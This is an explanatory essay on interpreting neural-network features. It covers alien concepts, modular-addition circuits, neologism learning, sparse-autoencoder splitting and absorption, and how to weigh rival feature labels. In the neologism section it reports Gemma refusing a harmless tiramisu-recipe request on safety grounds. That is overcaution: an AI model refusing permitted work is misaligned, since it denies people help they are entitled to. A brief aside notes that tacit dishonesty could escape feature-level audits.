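Still, there are limits on what could determine content. We should not believe someone who claims that a pet rock means "it's snowing" because of where its quartz crystals are. Cappelen and Dever compare content with a recession. A society without banks or jobs could have a recession if bartering slowed down, but a recession there could not consist of everyone needing a haircut. Similarly, an account of an AI system's contents has to explain what contents explain, such as why the system acts as it does.

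One of the two ways they suggest to communicate with such a system is bridging, which means finding a human content that is similar to the alien one, overlaps with it or corresponds to it in some regular way. For example, "I am in pain" and "ouch" differ in meaning, but anyone who treats one as the other will understand most of what is going on.

The other is integration, in which people adopt the alien content themselves. They could define "gloobish" as "whatever makes the system's red light flash", but they would learn no more from this than from someone pointing at the light. A feature's number in a dictionary, such as 34M/31164353, has the same limitation. Real integration requires "gloobish" to mean the property itself. People can use a specialist's term with its proper meaning before they fully understand it, but Cappelen and Dever are unsure whether people can defer to an AI system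 in this way.

### Different origins and different contents

*AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* treats whether a network's contents are alien as independent of whether the process that produced them is. On this view, a network could have contents like ours even though training is very unlike evolution or a human upbringing, and a familiar process could produce alien contents.

Chess provides some evidence that neural networks can learn concepts humans already use. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself without human supervision. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, cite a study by Thomas McGrath and colleagues, who found that AlphaZero picked up many human chess concepts early in training and then reinvented human opening theory. This may be because AlphaZero, despite its different origins,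 had to win the same game as human players.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report a more mixed result in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* for another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers, which the researchers describe as drifting towards "alien representations". Human concepts were harder to recover from the deeper layers, but the drop does not show what those layers represented instead. They may have discarded information that the network had already used.

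A better argument that networks represent concepts people lack is based on the networks' abilities. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines overtake people, because the machines will do things people don't yet know how to do. This is plausible, though a program can also outperform people by applying familiar concepts more accurately or by looking further ahead. Neither a network's origins nor its abilities can settle what a particular feature represents.

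### Addition on a circle

The best-known example of a feature that mathematics describes better than ordinary words comes from Nanda and colleagues' main experiment. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. Each number entered the network as a separate symbol, with nothing to indicate its size. The network first memorised the 30% of sums in its training data. It began to get nearly all the other sums right only after about 10,000 passes through that data, a delayed jump in accuracy known as grokking.

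The researchers found that the network converts each number, a, into angles:

angle of a = 360° × k × a / 113

It stores the sine and cosine of this angle for five values of k, called frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. To add two numbers, it adds their angles, and a full turn brings it back to the start, as on a clock. Beckmann and Queloz contrast this with a slide rule, which adds by moving along a straight line. The middle of the network combines the sines and cosines using identities from school trigonometry, such as

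cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

The last step scores every possible answer c with roughly a weighted sum, over the five frequencies, of the cosine of the angle of a + b − c. For 100 + 20, the right answer is 7, where every angle is zero and every cosine is 1, so with equal weights the score is 5. The first frequency alone can hardly distinguish 7 from the wrong answer 15, because its cosine for 15 is also about 1, but the five cosines for 15 (1.00, −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42) add up to only 1.4.

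This formula explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those scores with the formula's, the prediction error fell to about a fifth. When they instead removed the ten directions for the sines and cosines from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than random guessing. So the description passed a much stricter test than predicting when a feature fires, because it could replace the part of the network it described.

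Later studies found similar features in other kinds of network. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports them in recurrent networks and shows by intervention that accuracy depends on them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports them in image-generating networks that add numbers shown as pictures. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting weights determine which frequencies it ends up using.

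### Is "number" the wrong label?

The direction that tracks the cosine at frequency 14 activates most strongly for 0, then for 8 and 105, then 16 and 97, then 24 and 89. Someone labelling it from these examples might write "multiples of eight", which leaves out 105, 97 and 89, or might decide that the feature mixes two unrelated things.

The formula shows that the feature has a single pattern. Adding 8 turns the angle by about 357°, almost a full circle, so the activation barely changes. The same is true of subtracting 8, which takes 0 to 105 because 113 counts as 0.

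The label "number" is too coarse for this direction. It is true of every input, so it does not help predict which inputs produce a high activation. It suits the ten directions as a group much better, because together they identify the number. But the label would mislead a reader who took it to mean a quantity. These features do not represent 100 as larger than 20, and on the circle for frequency 14, the number 8 is closer to 0 than 1 is.

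In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "approximate coset" for sets such as 89, 97, 105, 0, 8, 16 and 24. An approximate coset is the set of numbers reached by taking a few equal steps forwards and backwards from a starting point. They proved that idealised first-layer neurons of this kind fire only on approximate cosets.

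The term also helped McCracken and colleagues explain how the whole network works. Each frequency narrows the answer down to an approximate coset, and the right answer is the number that belongs to all of these sets. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Earlier researchers had found two apparently different mechanisms. "Clocks" add the angles, and "pizzas" average the two points on the circle. McCracken and colleagues showed that both carry out this more general method.

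### Teaching a model a new word

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose that researchers create new words, or neologisms, for concepts that people and models do not share, partly because familiar labels encourage people to assume too much. For example, OpenAI researchers found a "sentiment neuron" whose activation correlated fairly well with whether a text was positive or negative. A new word for what the neuron tracked would remind readers that this may differ from human ideas of sentiment.

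Their method changes only a word's embedding, the list of numbers with which the word enters the network:

1. Researchers add a new word to the model's vocabulary and give it the embedding of an existing, unrelated word.
2. They write prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap. They pair each prompt with one answer that shows the concept and one that does not.
3. Training adjusts the new embedding so that the first answer becomes more likely, both in itself and relative to the second.

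All the other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues tried to capture what Google's Gemma model treats as a good answer in a new word. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained the word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Answers requested as "extremely" good in this sense averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good in this sense, Gemma refused on safety grounds. The scores differ only modestly, but the refusal suggests that the word captured something of Gemma's standard, because Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores.

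In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on seven simple concepts, with 2,100 training examples each. They also asked Gemma what the new words meant, although it had never seen a definition. Another model condensed Gemma's answers to twelve questions into one long description. To check the description, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way, a test they call plug-in evaluation.

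Each score below is the percentage of the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training examples that a method closed. For instance, Gemma normally wrote 42.9 sentences and the one-sentence examples averaged 1.2, so a score of 98% means Gemma wrote about two sentences.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
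| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average for all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions usually worked well, but a high score does not prove that a description is accurate. The description for wrong answers was an instruction for Gemma to reply with a random word or a string of characters, or to add misspellings. Such replies would count as wrong, but a reader would not learn from the description that the concept was simply "incorrect".

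Some synonyms, which Hewitt and colleagues call machine-only synonyms, worked for models but would make little sense to people. In an early trial, Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym for the new word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average answer length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never been exposed to the new word.

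Most of these concepts already have human names, so the experiments test the method more than they reveal concepts people have no words for. The closest to an exception is a new word for answers that would be more probable than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% with five examples in the prompt. For short answers, the examples worked better than the new word (92% versus 74%).

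To name an existing feature in this way, researchers could train the word on pairs of answers from the model, one written with the feature turned up and one with it unchanged. The model could then use the word, but people would still need a description or examples to understand it, as they would with "gloobish".

### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people did not know but could learn. They compared pairs of contrasting cases to find directions in its activations that represented concepts. The journal version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), explains that they used convex optimisation, a mathematical search in which any solution that is best among its neighbours is also best overall.

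Four top grandmasters, all of whom had won a world championship title, then studied how AlphaZero handled positions that involved the concepts. Afterwards, they chose better moves in positions of that kind. The players had no formula or established name for the concepts, so they learned mainly from examples.

The study by Schut and colleagues is good evidence that a network can contain something useful that experts had not noticed but could learn. It is weaker evidence that the grandmasters acquired AlphaZero's own concepts, because a player could learn a narrower rule that leads to the same moves in the test positions. Researchers could check this by asking players to sort new positions by whether the concept applies, then comparing their answers with the activations along AlphaZero's direction.

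### What each kind of description predicts

The frequency-14 feature is simple enough to describe in five ways. In the last row of the table, "position among other features" means how the feature relates to features researchers have already described.

| Form | Description of the feature | What a reader can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Long paraphrase | "Fires on multiples of eight, and on 113 minus a multiple of eight, most strongly when the multiple is small" | The 29 numbers with the highest activations, but not the exact values |
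| New word | "Fires on the approximate coset around 0 with step 8" | Much the same, for readers who know the term |
| Examples | 0, 8, 105, 16, 97 | Probably 24 and 89, but perhaps not 56 |
| Formula | cos(360° × 14a / 113) | The activation for every number, apart from its scale |
| Position among other features | "A quarter turn from the sine feature at the same frequency" | How the two features vary together, but no activations unless the reader already understands the other feature |

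A formula is the best description here, but few features have one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that this kind of mathematics is specific to modular addition, and nobody has a comparable formula for desperation. Examples are easier to collect and were enough for the grandmasters, although a reader has to guess how to extend them. Describing a feature by its position among other features is useful when a network's states form a map. If a feature lies between those for turquoise and blue, a reader can guess which colours activate it even if those colours have no name.

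The case for new words over long paraphrases depends more on convenience than on prediction, because Gemma's long descriptions worked almost as well on average. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that existing language may be able to describe any concept, but argue that people would struggle to talk about houses if they had to define "house" every time. A short word is also easier to combine with others, as in "houseboat". A paraphrase should be enough for a feature that researchers will mention only once.

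### Alien content or a bad mixture

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) discuss neuron 25:20 in GPT-2, which GPT-4 tentatively linked to truth, skin or sun. They suggest that the neuron might respond to a single content that humans lack, and which only looks to us like an odd list. But they warn that such results alone do not show that a network has contents humans lack.

Sceptics would reply that the neuron is more likely to be a bad unit of analysis. Superposition would lead many neurons to respond to unrelated things. Language models can also describe SAE features much better than they can describe neurons, which suggests that many strange neurons are mixtures of more ordinary features.

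This does not explain every case. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, discusses work by Ilyas and colleagues on image classifiers that can be fooled by changes too small for people to see. These classifiers use patterns that people do not, such as a texture typical of sweaters, to reliably predict the right answer in ordinary images. The patterns also work on new images, so they are not just noise. Freiesleben's own test for whether part of a network represents a concept is close to Harding's information and use criteria.

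To tell an alien content from a mixture, researchers should first look for a better way to divide up or order the activity. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, did this for networks that multiply modulo 113. Earlier researchers had reported that such networks seemed to use every frequency at once, with no simple structure. Nguyen reordered the numbers by the exponent of 3 that produces them, which puts 9 (3²) at position 2 and 27 (3³) at position 3. Multiplying 9 by 27 then means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113.

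In the new order, four frequencies stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their activity at a single frequency, while none did in the ordinary order. The network was using the same circular method as for addition, and its activity had looked disordered because of how researchers had arranged the numbers.

If researchers find no better division or ordering, they can compare the feature's effects in different contexts. If removing neuron 25:20 changed predictions about skin in one text and about the sun in another, and no single rule connected the changes, that would suggest the neuron represents a mixture. If one rule predicted all the effects, including those in texts the researchers had not used to find it, it would be more plausible that the neuron represents a single unfamiliar thing.

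If a neuron fires on texts about truth, skin and the sun, researchers can test whether it represents a single unnamed concept or a mixture of unrelated ones. They can show people, or a second network, examples of the neuron firing on texts about truth and skin, then ask them to predict its activation on texts about the sun. The examples should improve the predictions if the neuron represents a single concept, but not if it represents an unrelated mixture.

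If the second network succeeded and people kept failing after plenty of practice, that would be some evidence, though not conclusive, that the feature represents something humans cannot grasp. People might still succeed if someone found a better way to present the examples, as Nguyen did by reordering the numbers.

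## Choosing between descriptions that fit equally well

When two descriptions of a feature fit the evidence equally well, researchers may need more data. But if both descriptions predict the same result for every experiment, more data won't distinguish them. Researchers then have to choose on other grounds or report both.

### Weighing three descriptions

Suppose researchers are studying a feature like the Golden Gate Bridge feature and have three candidate descriptions: "the bridge", "San Francisco landmarks" and "the words 'Golden Gate'". After reading some activating passages, they give these descriptions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. (All the numbers here are made up for illustration.)

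They then try a text that describes the bridge without naming it, and the feature fires. They put the probability of this result at 0.9 if the feature represents the bridge, 0.7 if it represents landmarks, and 0.05 if it represents the words, which the text does not contain. To apply Bayes' rule, they multiply each starting probability by the matching likelihood, then divide each product by the sum of the products. The products are 0.45, 0.21 and 0.01, which add up to 0.67, so the probability of "the bridge" rises to 0.45/0.67, or about 0.67.

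Next they try a text about Alcatraz, and the feature does not activate. They would expect this if the feature represents the bridge or the words, but not if it represents landmarks.

| Description | Start | Likelihood of firing on the unnamed bridge | After first test | Likelihood of silence on Alcatraz | After second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
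| San Francisco landmarks | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| The words "Golden Gate" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

Each test mainly counts against one rival description, so researchers learn more from a few tests aimed at different rivals than from many similar ones. The starting probabilities matter less as evidence builds up. A sceptic who began with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would reach 0.66, 0.24 and 0.09 after the same two tests.

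How much data researchers need depends on how close the rivals are. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a formula for this. Suppose researchers score C descriptions by how often each one correctly predicts whether a feature fires, using n random inputs. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, every score is within r of its true value, where

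r = √[ln(2C/δ) / 2n]

With 1,000 descriptions, 10,000 inputs and δ at 0.05, r is 2.3 percentage points. Halving r takes four times as many inputs. Rare subjects require far more. If one input in a thousand mentions the bridge, researchers have only ten inputs out of the 10,000 for estimating how often the feature fires when the bridge is mentioned. r is then 73 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

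### A rival that more data cannot remove

Now add a fourth description, "inputs whose topic is the bridge". Suppose it predicts exactly the same activations as "the bridge", and that researchers divide the original 0.5 between the two, giving 0.3 to "the bridge" and 0.2 to the topic. Bayes' rule for the ratio between them is

P(bridge | result) / P(topic | result) = [P(bridge) / P(topic)] × [P(result | bridge) / P(result | topic)]

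The last fraction is always 1, because each result is equally likely under both descriptions. The ratio starts at 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. After the two tests, the probabilities are about 0.51 and 0.34, and the ratio is still 1.5. A million further tests could rule out every other description and bring these two close to 0.6 and 0.4, but the preference for the first would come entirely from the starting probabilities.

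In statistics, a problem is identifiable if the evidence could in principle single out one answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that many common questions in interpretability are not identifiable as researchers currently pose them, and recommends reporting all the equally good explanations for those questions.

A different kind of experiment will sometimes break the tie. The paper gives the example of a small network that copies its input X, which is always 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The output therefore always equals X. To find out which units produce the output, researchers test each answer by switching off the units it leaves out. "Only A", "only B" and "both" all pass, because the output still equals X in each case. But if the researchers force A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, whereas "only B" predicts 0. Forcing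 B to 1 rules out "only A" in the same way, which leaves "both". Adding tests can only shrink the set of answers that fit perfectly.

In the same way, changing a feature can distinguish "the bridge" from some rivals that predict the same activations, but not from "inputs whose topic is the bridge" if both descriptions give the feature the same causes and effects. To choose between them, researchers would need a theory of content and facts about why training produced the feature. Even then, both descriptions could be right, as Bergman argues for the frog's cell, in which case researchers should not treat them as competitors.

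### When the unit itself is unsettled

In the cases so far, the researchers had a single feature to describe. But with a sparse autoencoder, what counts as a feature depends partly on the size of the dictionary and other training choices.

Using a larger dictionary can cause feature splitting, in which several narrower entries replace a broad one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into entries for commas, full stops and question marks. No entry then represents punctuation in general, although that may be the category the network uses.

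A split in an SAE's dictionary does not show that the network makes the same distinctions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with only two underlying features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed entries scored better on the SAE's training objective than the best two-entry dictionary, so the objective can favor splits that match nothing in the data.

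Absorption is a related problem in which a general feature stops firing on inputs where a more specific one fires instead. Suppose a network represents "begins with S" and "the word 'short'" along two perpendicular directions, each with a strength of 1 when the model reads "short". An SAE could use one entry for each direction, with activations that add up to 2. It could also tilt the "short" entry to cover both directions and leave the S entry inactive on this word, which requires a total activation of only √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, but SAE training penalises the sum of the activations, so it favours the tilted entry.

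Chanin and colleagues, whose argument this example adapts, found such a case in Gemma 2 2B. An entry for words beginning with S did not fire on "short", but an entry for that word did. Removing the "short" entry made the model much less likely to give the right first letter, while removing any other entry had little effect. A researcher who saw only the S entry might conclude that the network had failed to recognise the first letter of "short", when the SAE had recorded that information in the "short" entry. Absorption may also explain why Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature was inactive on the prefix "al-".

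Larger dictionaries can also combine things that the network represents separately. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network with features for three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have these six entries, while a large one might have nine entries for combinations such as "blue square", because training penalises activating two entries more than activating one. To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the directions in another SAE's dictionary. It broke an "Einstein" entry down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Shi and colleagues report that the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. They add that this test did not use the network's activations or change its behaviour, so it does not establish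 that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from these parts.

Two dictionaries can even tie on both of the SAE's training penalties. Suppose a layer has three neurons with activations of (1, 1, 0). One dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), labelled "bridges" and "San Francisco". Another contains (0.5, 0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, 0.5, −0.71), labelled "landmarks" and "California". Both pairs add up to (1, 1, 0), and every direction has a length of one, so each dictionary reconstructs the state perfectly using two entries with an activation of 1. Yet they give a reader different descriptions of that state. Other inputs might favour one dictionary. For instance, if the network often produces (1, 0, 0), the first dictionary needs only one entry for it, while the second cannot reproduce it.

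It is less clear how much a dictionary depends on the SAE's random starting weights. When Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 entries from different starting weights, 94% of the entries in one had a close match in the other. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports less agreement. One possible reason it gives is that some features may not be single directions, so SAEs could approximate them with different sets of directions. Gerasimov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that the entries most likely to reappear in a new training run carried most of the useful information. Many of the other entries responded to rare surface patterns. These entries changed from run to run but together covered much the same part of the activation space, so a description of the group may be more reliable than a label for any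 one entry.

### One true decomposition or several

Many researchers hope to find the one correct way to divide a network into parts, which Lee Sharkey and colleagues compare to carving it at its joints. On this view, feature splitting means that SAEs have not yet found the correct division.

Williams and colleagues question whether there is a single correct way to divide a network into units. Biologists explain the same animal in terms of organs, cells and molecules. They can use the firing of a neuron to help explain behaviour, and they can explain the firing itself by the opening and closing of ion channels. Which level matters more depends on what the biologist wants to know, and neither is the real one. Williams and colleagues recommend the same attitude, called explanatory pluralism, towards networks. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction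 and intervention for a given purpose, so "punctuation marks" and "commas" could both be good units.

There are other reasons to doubt that a complete catalogue of simple features exists. "Dog" seems like a simple concept, but we could also treat it as a combination of breeds, and nothing about dogs determines where to stop dividing. A dictionary could keep growing until it had one entry for every training example, which would make it precise but not general. Some internal states may also have no counterpart in the input. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and a label based on the program's inputs would not explain what the counter does.

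Some of a network's knowledge may not be represented by features. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit representations from tacit ones, which exist only in how a system is disposed to behave. A chess program that searches thousands of continuations may select a move without any internal state that represents the reason. If a language model's dishonesty worked like this, an auditor could label every feature correctly and still miss the dishonesty.

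Pluralism does not make every decomposition acceptable. The S entry's gap at "short" is hard to defend as another level of description, because it comes from the SAE's penalty and serves no explanatory purpose. Once researchers have settled on a question, there may be only one right answer to it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point by arguing that the choice of what to explain depends on the researcher's aims, but the search for the best explanation does not. The paper adds that people who believe in one true algorithm still need evidence that singles it out.

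Whether an entry should be labelled "commas" or "punctuation" depends on what someone wants to do with it. "Commas" is the right level of detail for someone who wants to stop a model from overusing commas. Someone who wants to know whether the model treats punctuation as a category can test this by suppressing the comma, full-stop and question-mark entries separately. If all three changes have the same effect on later processing, the entries are probably parts of one unit.

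### Which tie-breakers bear on truth

A feature's causal role bears directly on whether a description of it is true, at least for anyone who accepts the use criterion. If two descriptions predict the same activations but only one correctly predicts what happens when researchers change the feature, that is a good reason to prefer that description.

Stability across datasets is also evidence of whether a label is true. The label "the bridge" implies that the feature will fire on the bridge in novels, news reports and travel guides, so a failure in any of them counts against the label. The obvious label for BERT's neuron 221 involved songs, and it failed such a test when Bolukbasi and colleagues tried Wikipedia.

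A description is also somewhat more likely to be right if it makes sense alongside those of neighbouring features. Suppose another entry fires equally on Alcatraz, the cable cars and the bridge. "San Francisco landmarks" is then less likely to describe the bridge feature, because a second entry for the same thing would add little to an SAE. But this is weak evidence, because many features in McCann's data shared a label, and labels from the same method can share the same mistakes.

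The value of a short description is harder to assess. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites the philosopher Richard Swinburne's view that simplicity can be evidence of truth. This is plausible when the longer description has extra clauses that were added one at a time to cover exceptions, since such a description can fit chance patterns in the data. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that interpretability has no agreed measure of simplicity. Word counts are a poor measure because they depend on which words a language has. For example, "approximate coset" is a short label only because McCracken and colleagues invented the term.

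The simplest description can also be wrong. In the network with two copied units, "only A" and "only B" are each simpler than "both", but "both" is correct. Simplicity also gives no reason to prefer "only A" to "only B", since exchanging the two units leaves the network unchanged.

Convenience for the researcher's question can justify using the shorter label "Paris", but it is not evidence that the feature represents the city. On the theory of deployment functions, what a model's features represent depends partly on what people use the model for, but not on what a researcher wants to do with the label.

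None of this evidence favours "the bridge" over "inputs whose topic is the bridge". The two descriptions make equally stable predictions, imply the same causal role, and fit equally well with the neighbouring features. "The bridge" is shorter, which is reason enough to use it in conversation but not to call the other description false.

### Reporting a set of descriptions

Researchers can report a set of candidates that probably includes the best description. Yan and colleagues do this with a statistical method called the bootstrap, which they apply to neurons in image classifiers:

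1. They create 100 new datasets, each as large as the original, by drawing images from it at random. They can draw the same image more than once, so each dataset repeats some images and omits others.
2. They run the same labelling method on every dataset and record the concept it chooses.
3. They count how often the method chose each concept.
4. Starting with the most frequent concept, they add others in order until the set accounts for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

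For example, if the method chose "bridge" 70 times, "tower" 20 times and "cable" 6 times, the set would contain all three. Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability that the set includes the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is on the list of candidates and fits the neuron better than any other by some fixed margin.

They tested two labelling methods on three image networks. NetDissect compares the parts of an image that activate a neuron with regions people have annotated, and CLIP-Dissect uses a model that matches images with text.

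| Network | Method | Average share of runs won by the top concept | Average number of concepts needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | NetDissect | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | NetDissect | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | NetDissect | 27.8% | 6.99 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.61 |

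A published list with one label per neuron would hide these differences. NetDissect would often have given a typical ConvNeXt neuron a different label if the sample of images had been slightly different. In one test with CLIP-Dissect, 100 extra runs added only about 30% to the running time, because the network has to process each image only once.

The guarantee depends on its assumptions, including that the list of candidates contains the right description. Yan and colleagues give the example of a neuron in a chest X-ray model that seems to represent cloudy areas of the lung but actually responds to markings that a particular hospital adds to its images. If "hospital markings" is not on the list, no set can include the right description. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) point out in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* that such lists usually come from human-annotated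 datasets, so they can omit concepts or describe them at the wrong level of detail. Their method lets users add any concept they can name and combine concepts, as in "white cats or dogs". This makes the list easier to extend, but someone still has to think of hospital markings as a possibility.

The assumption about the margin fails when two descriptions fit equally well. Suppose "the bridge" and "inputs whose topic is the bridge" tie, and the program breaks ties by choosing whichever comes first on the list. The same description will then win all 100 runs, and the set will have one member. A small set can therefore mean either that the evidence is decisive or that the tie-breaking rule concealed a tie. Researchers should group descriptions that make identical predictions before counting.

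Resampling one dataset also does not show whether a label would change on a different one. For example, BERT's neuron 221 might have kept the same label in every sample of Quora questions. The proof also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, but they all draw on the same images, so the calculated probability may be too high.

### Six levels of claim

A report should also state what kind of claim the evidence supports. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels, which would mean roughly the following for the bridge feature.

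| Level | Claim |
|---|---|
| 1. Representation | Some method can predict from the activations whether the input concerns the bridge, and does better than a guess made without them |
| 2. Accessibility | A particular kind of method, such as a linear probe, can do this to a stated accuracy |
| 3. Identification | Researchers have found the direction that the network itself uses |
| 4. Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations |
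| 5. Causal deployment | Changing the feature changes the model's behaviour through the expected pathway |
| 6. Mechanistic faithfulness | The account correctly predicts the results of experiments it was not fitted to |

A feature can meet one level without meeting the levels below it. For instance, amplifying a direction may change a model's behaviour as expected even if the network normally uses a slightly different direction. Shi and colleagues think the 2024 amplification experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet support level 5 for the particular changes that Templeton and colleagues made. Splitting and absorption leave level 3 in doubt.

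### Four ways to go wrong

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested so many spots that some matched by chance, and they had not corrected for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has similar problems, and distinguishes four failure modes. Applied to labels, they look like this.

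| Failure mode | How it affects a label | What researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The label changes with the sample of text, the random starting weights or the labelling run | Repeat the procedure and report how much the results vary |
| Misspecification | Even the best description of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a feature needs a formula but the prompt asks for five words | Report how badly it fits, and allow other kinds of description |
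| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible descriptions fit equally well | Report all of them, or run a test that separates them |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | Researchers measure when a feature fires but claim that the network uses it | Make a weaker claim, or test the stronger one |

More data mainly reduces estimation error. If the measurement does not match the claim, more data only makes the wrong measurement more precise.

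Comparing a network with copies that have random weights is a cheap way to catch some mismatches. If researchers test B random copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. The paper applied this test to BERT with 100 random copies. Probes at every layer told positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but not significantly better than probes trained on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, probes significantly outperformed those trained on the random copies only at BERT's middle layers.

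BERT may still carry information about sentiment, since much of that information is already in the words of a review and remains after random processing. The result counts against the stronger claim that the probes had found something BERT learned to compute. A researcher who labels a direction "sentiment" should therefore specify which of these claims they mean.

### Rewriting a label

Anthropic's page for the 2024 demonstration called feature 34M/31164353 "the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge". This goes further than the evidence, because it picks one kind of content and implies that the feature fires whenever the bridge comes up. A justified entry could read:

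The feature called "Golden Gate Bridge" activates on references to the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. It activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. When the feature is set to ten times its normal maximum, the model describes itself as the bridge. We don't know how often the feature stays inactive when the bridge is mentioned, or whether the network uses this exact direction. The feature could still represent the bridge, inputs whose topic is the bridge, or a tendency to mention the bridge.

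The entry leaves out the 0.86 from the worked example because the probabilities in that example were invented. Researchers with real estimates could include them, along with their starting probabilities, so that readers with different initial opinions can redo the calculation.

Researchers can also use the descriptions they haven't ruled out to decide what to test next. If the feature stays active while the model solves an unrelated sum and shows no sign of returning to the subject of the bridge, they can rule out "a tendency to mention the bridge". The other two descriptions would remain, and a dashboard could keep displaying "Golden Gate Bridge" as the short name for both.
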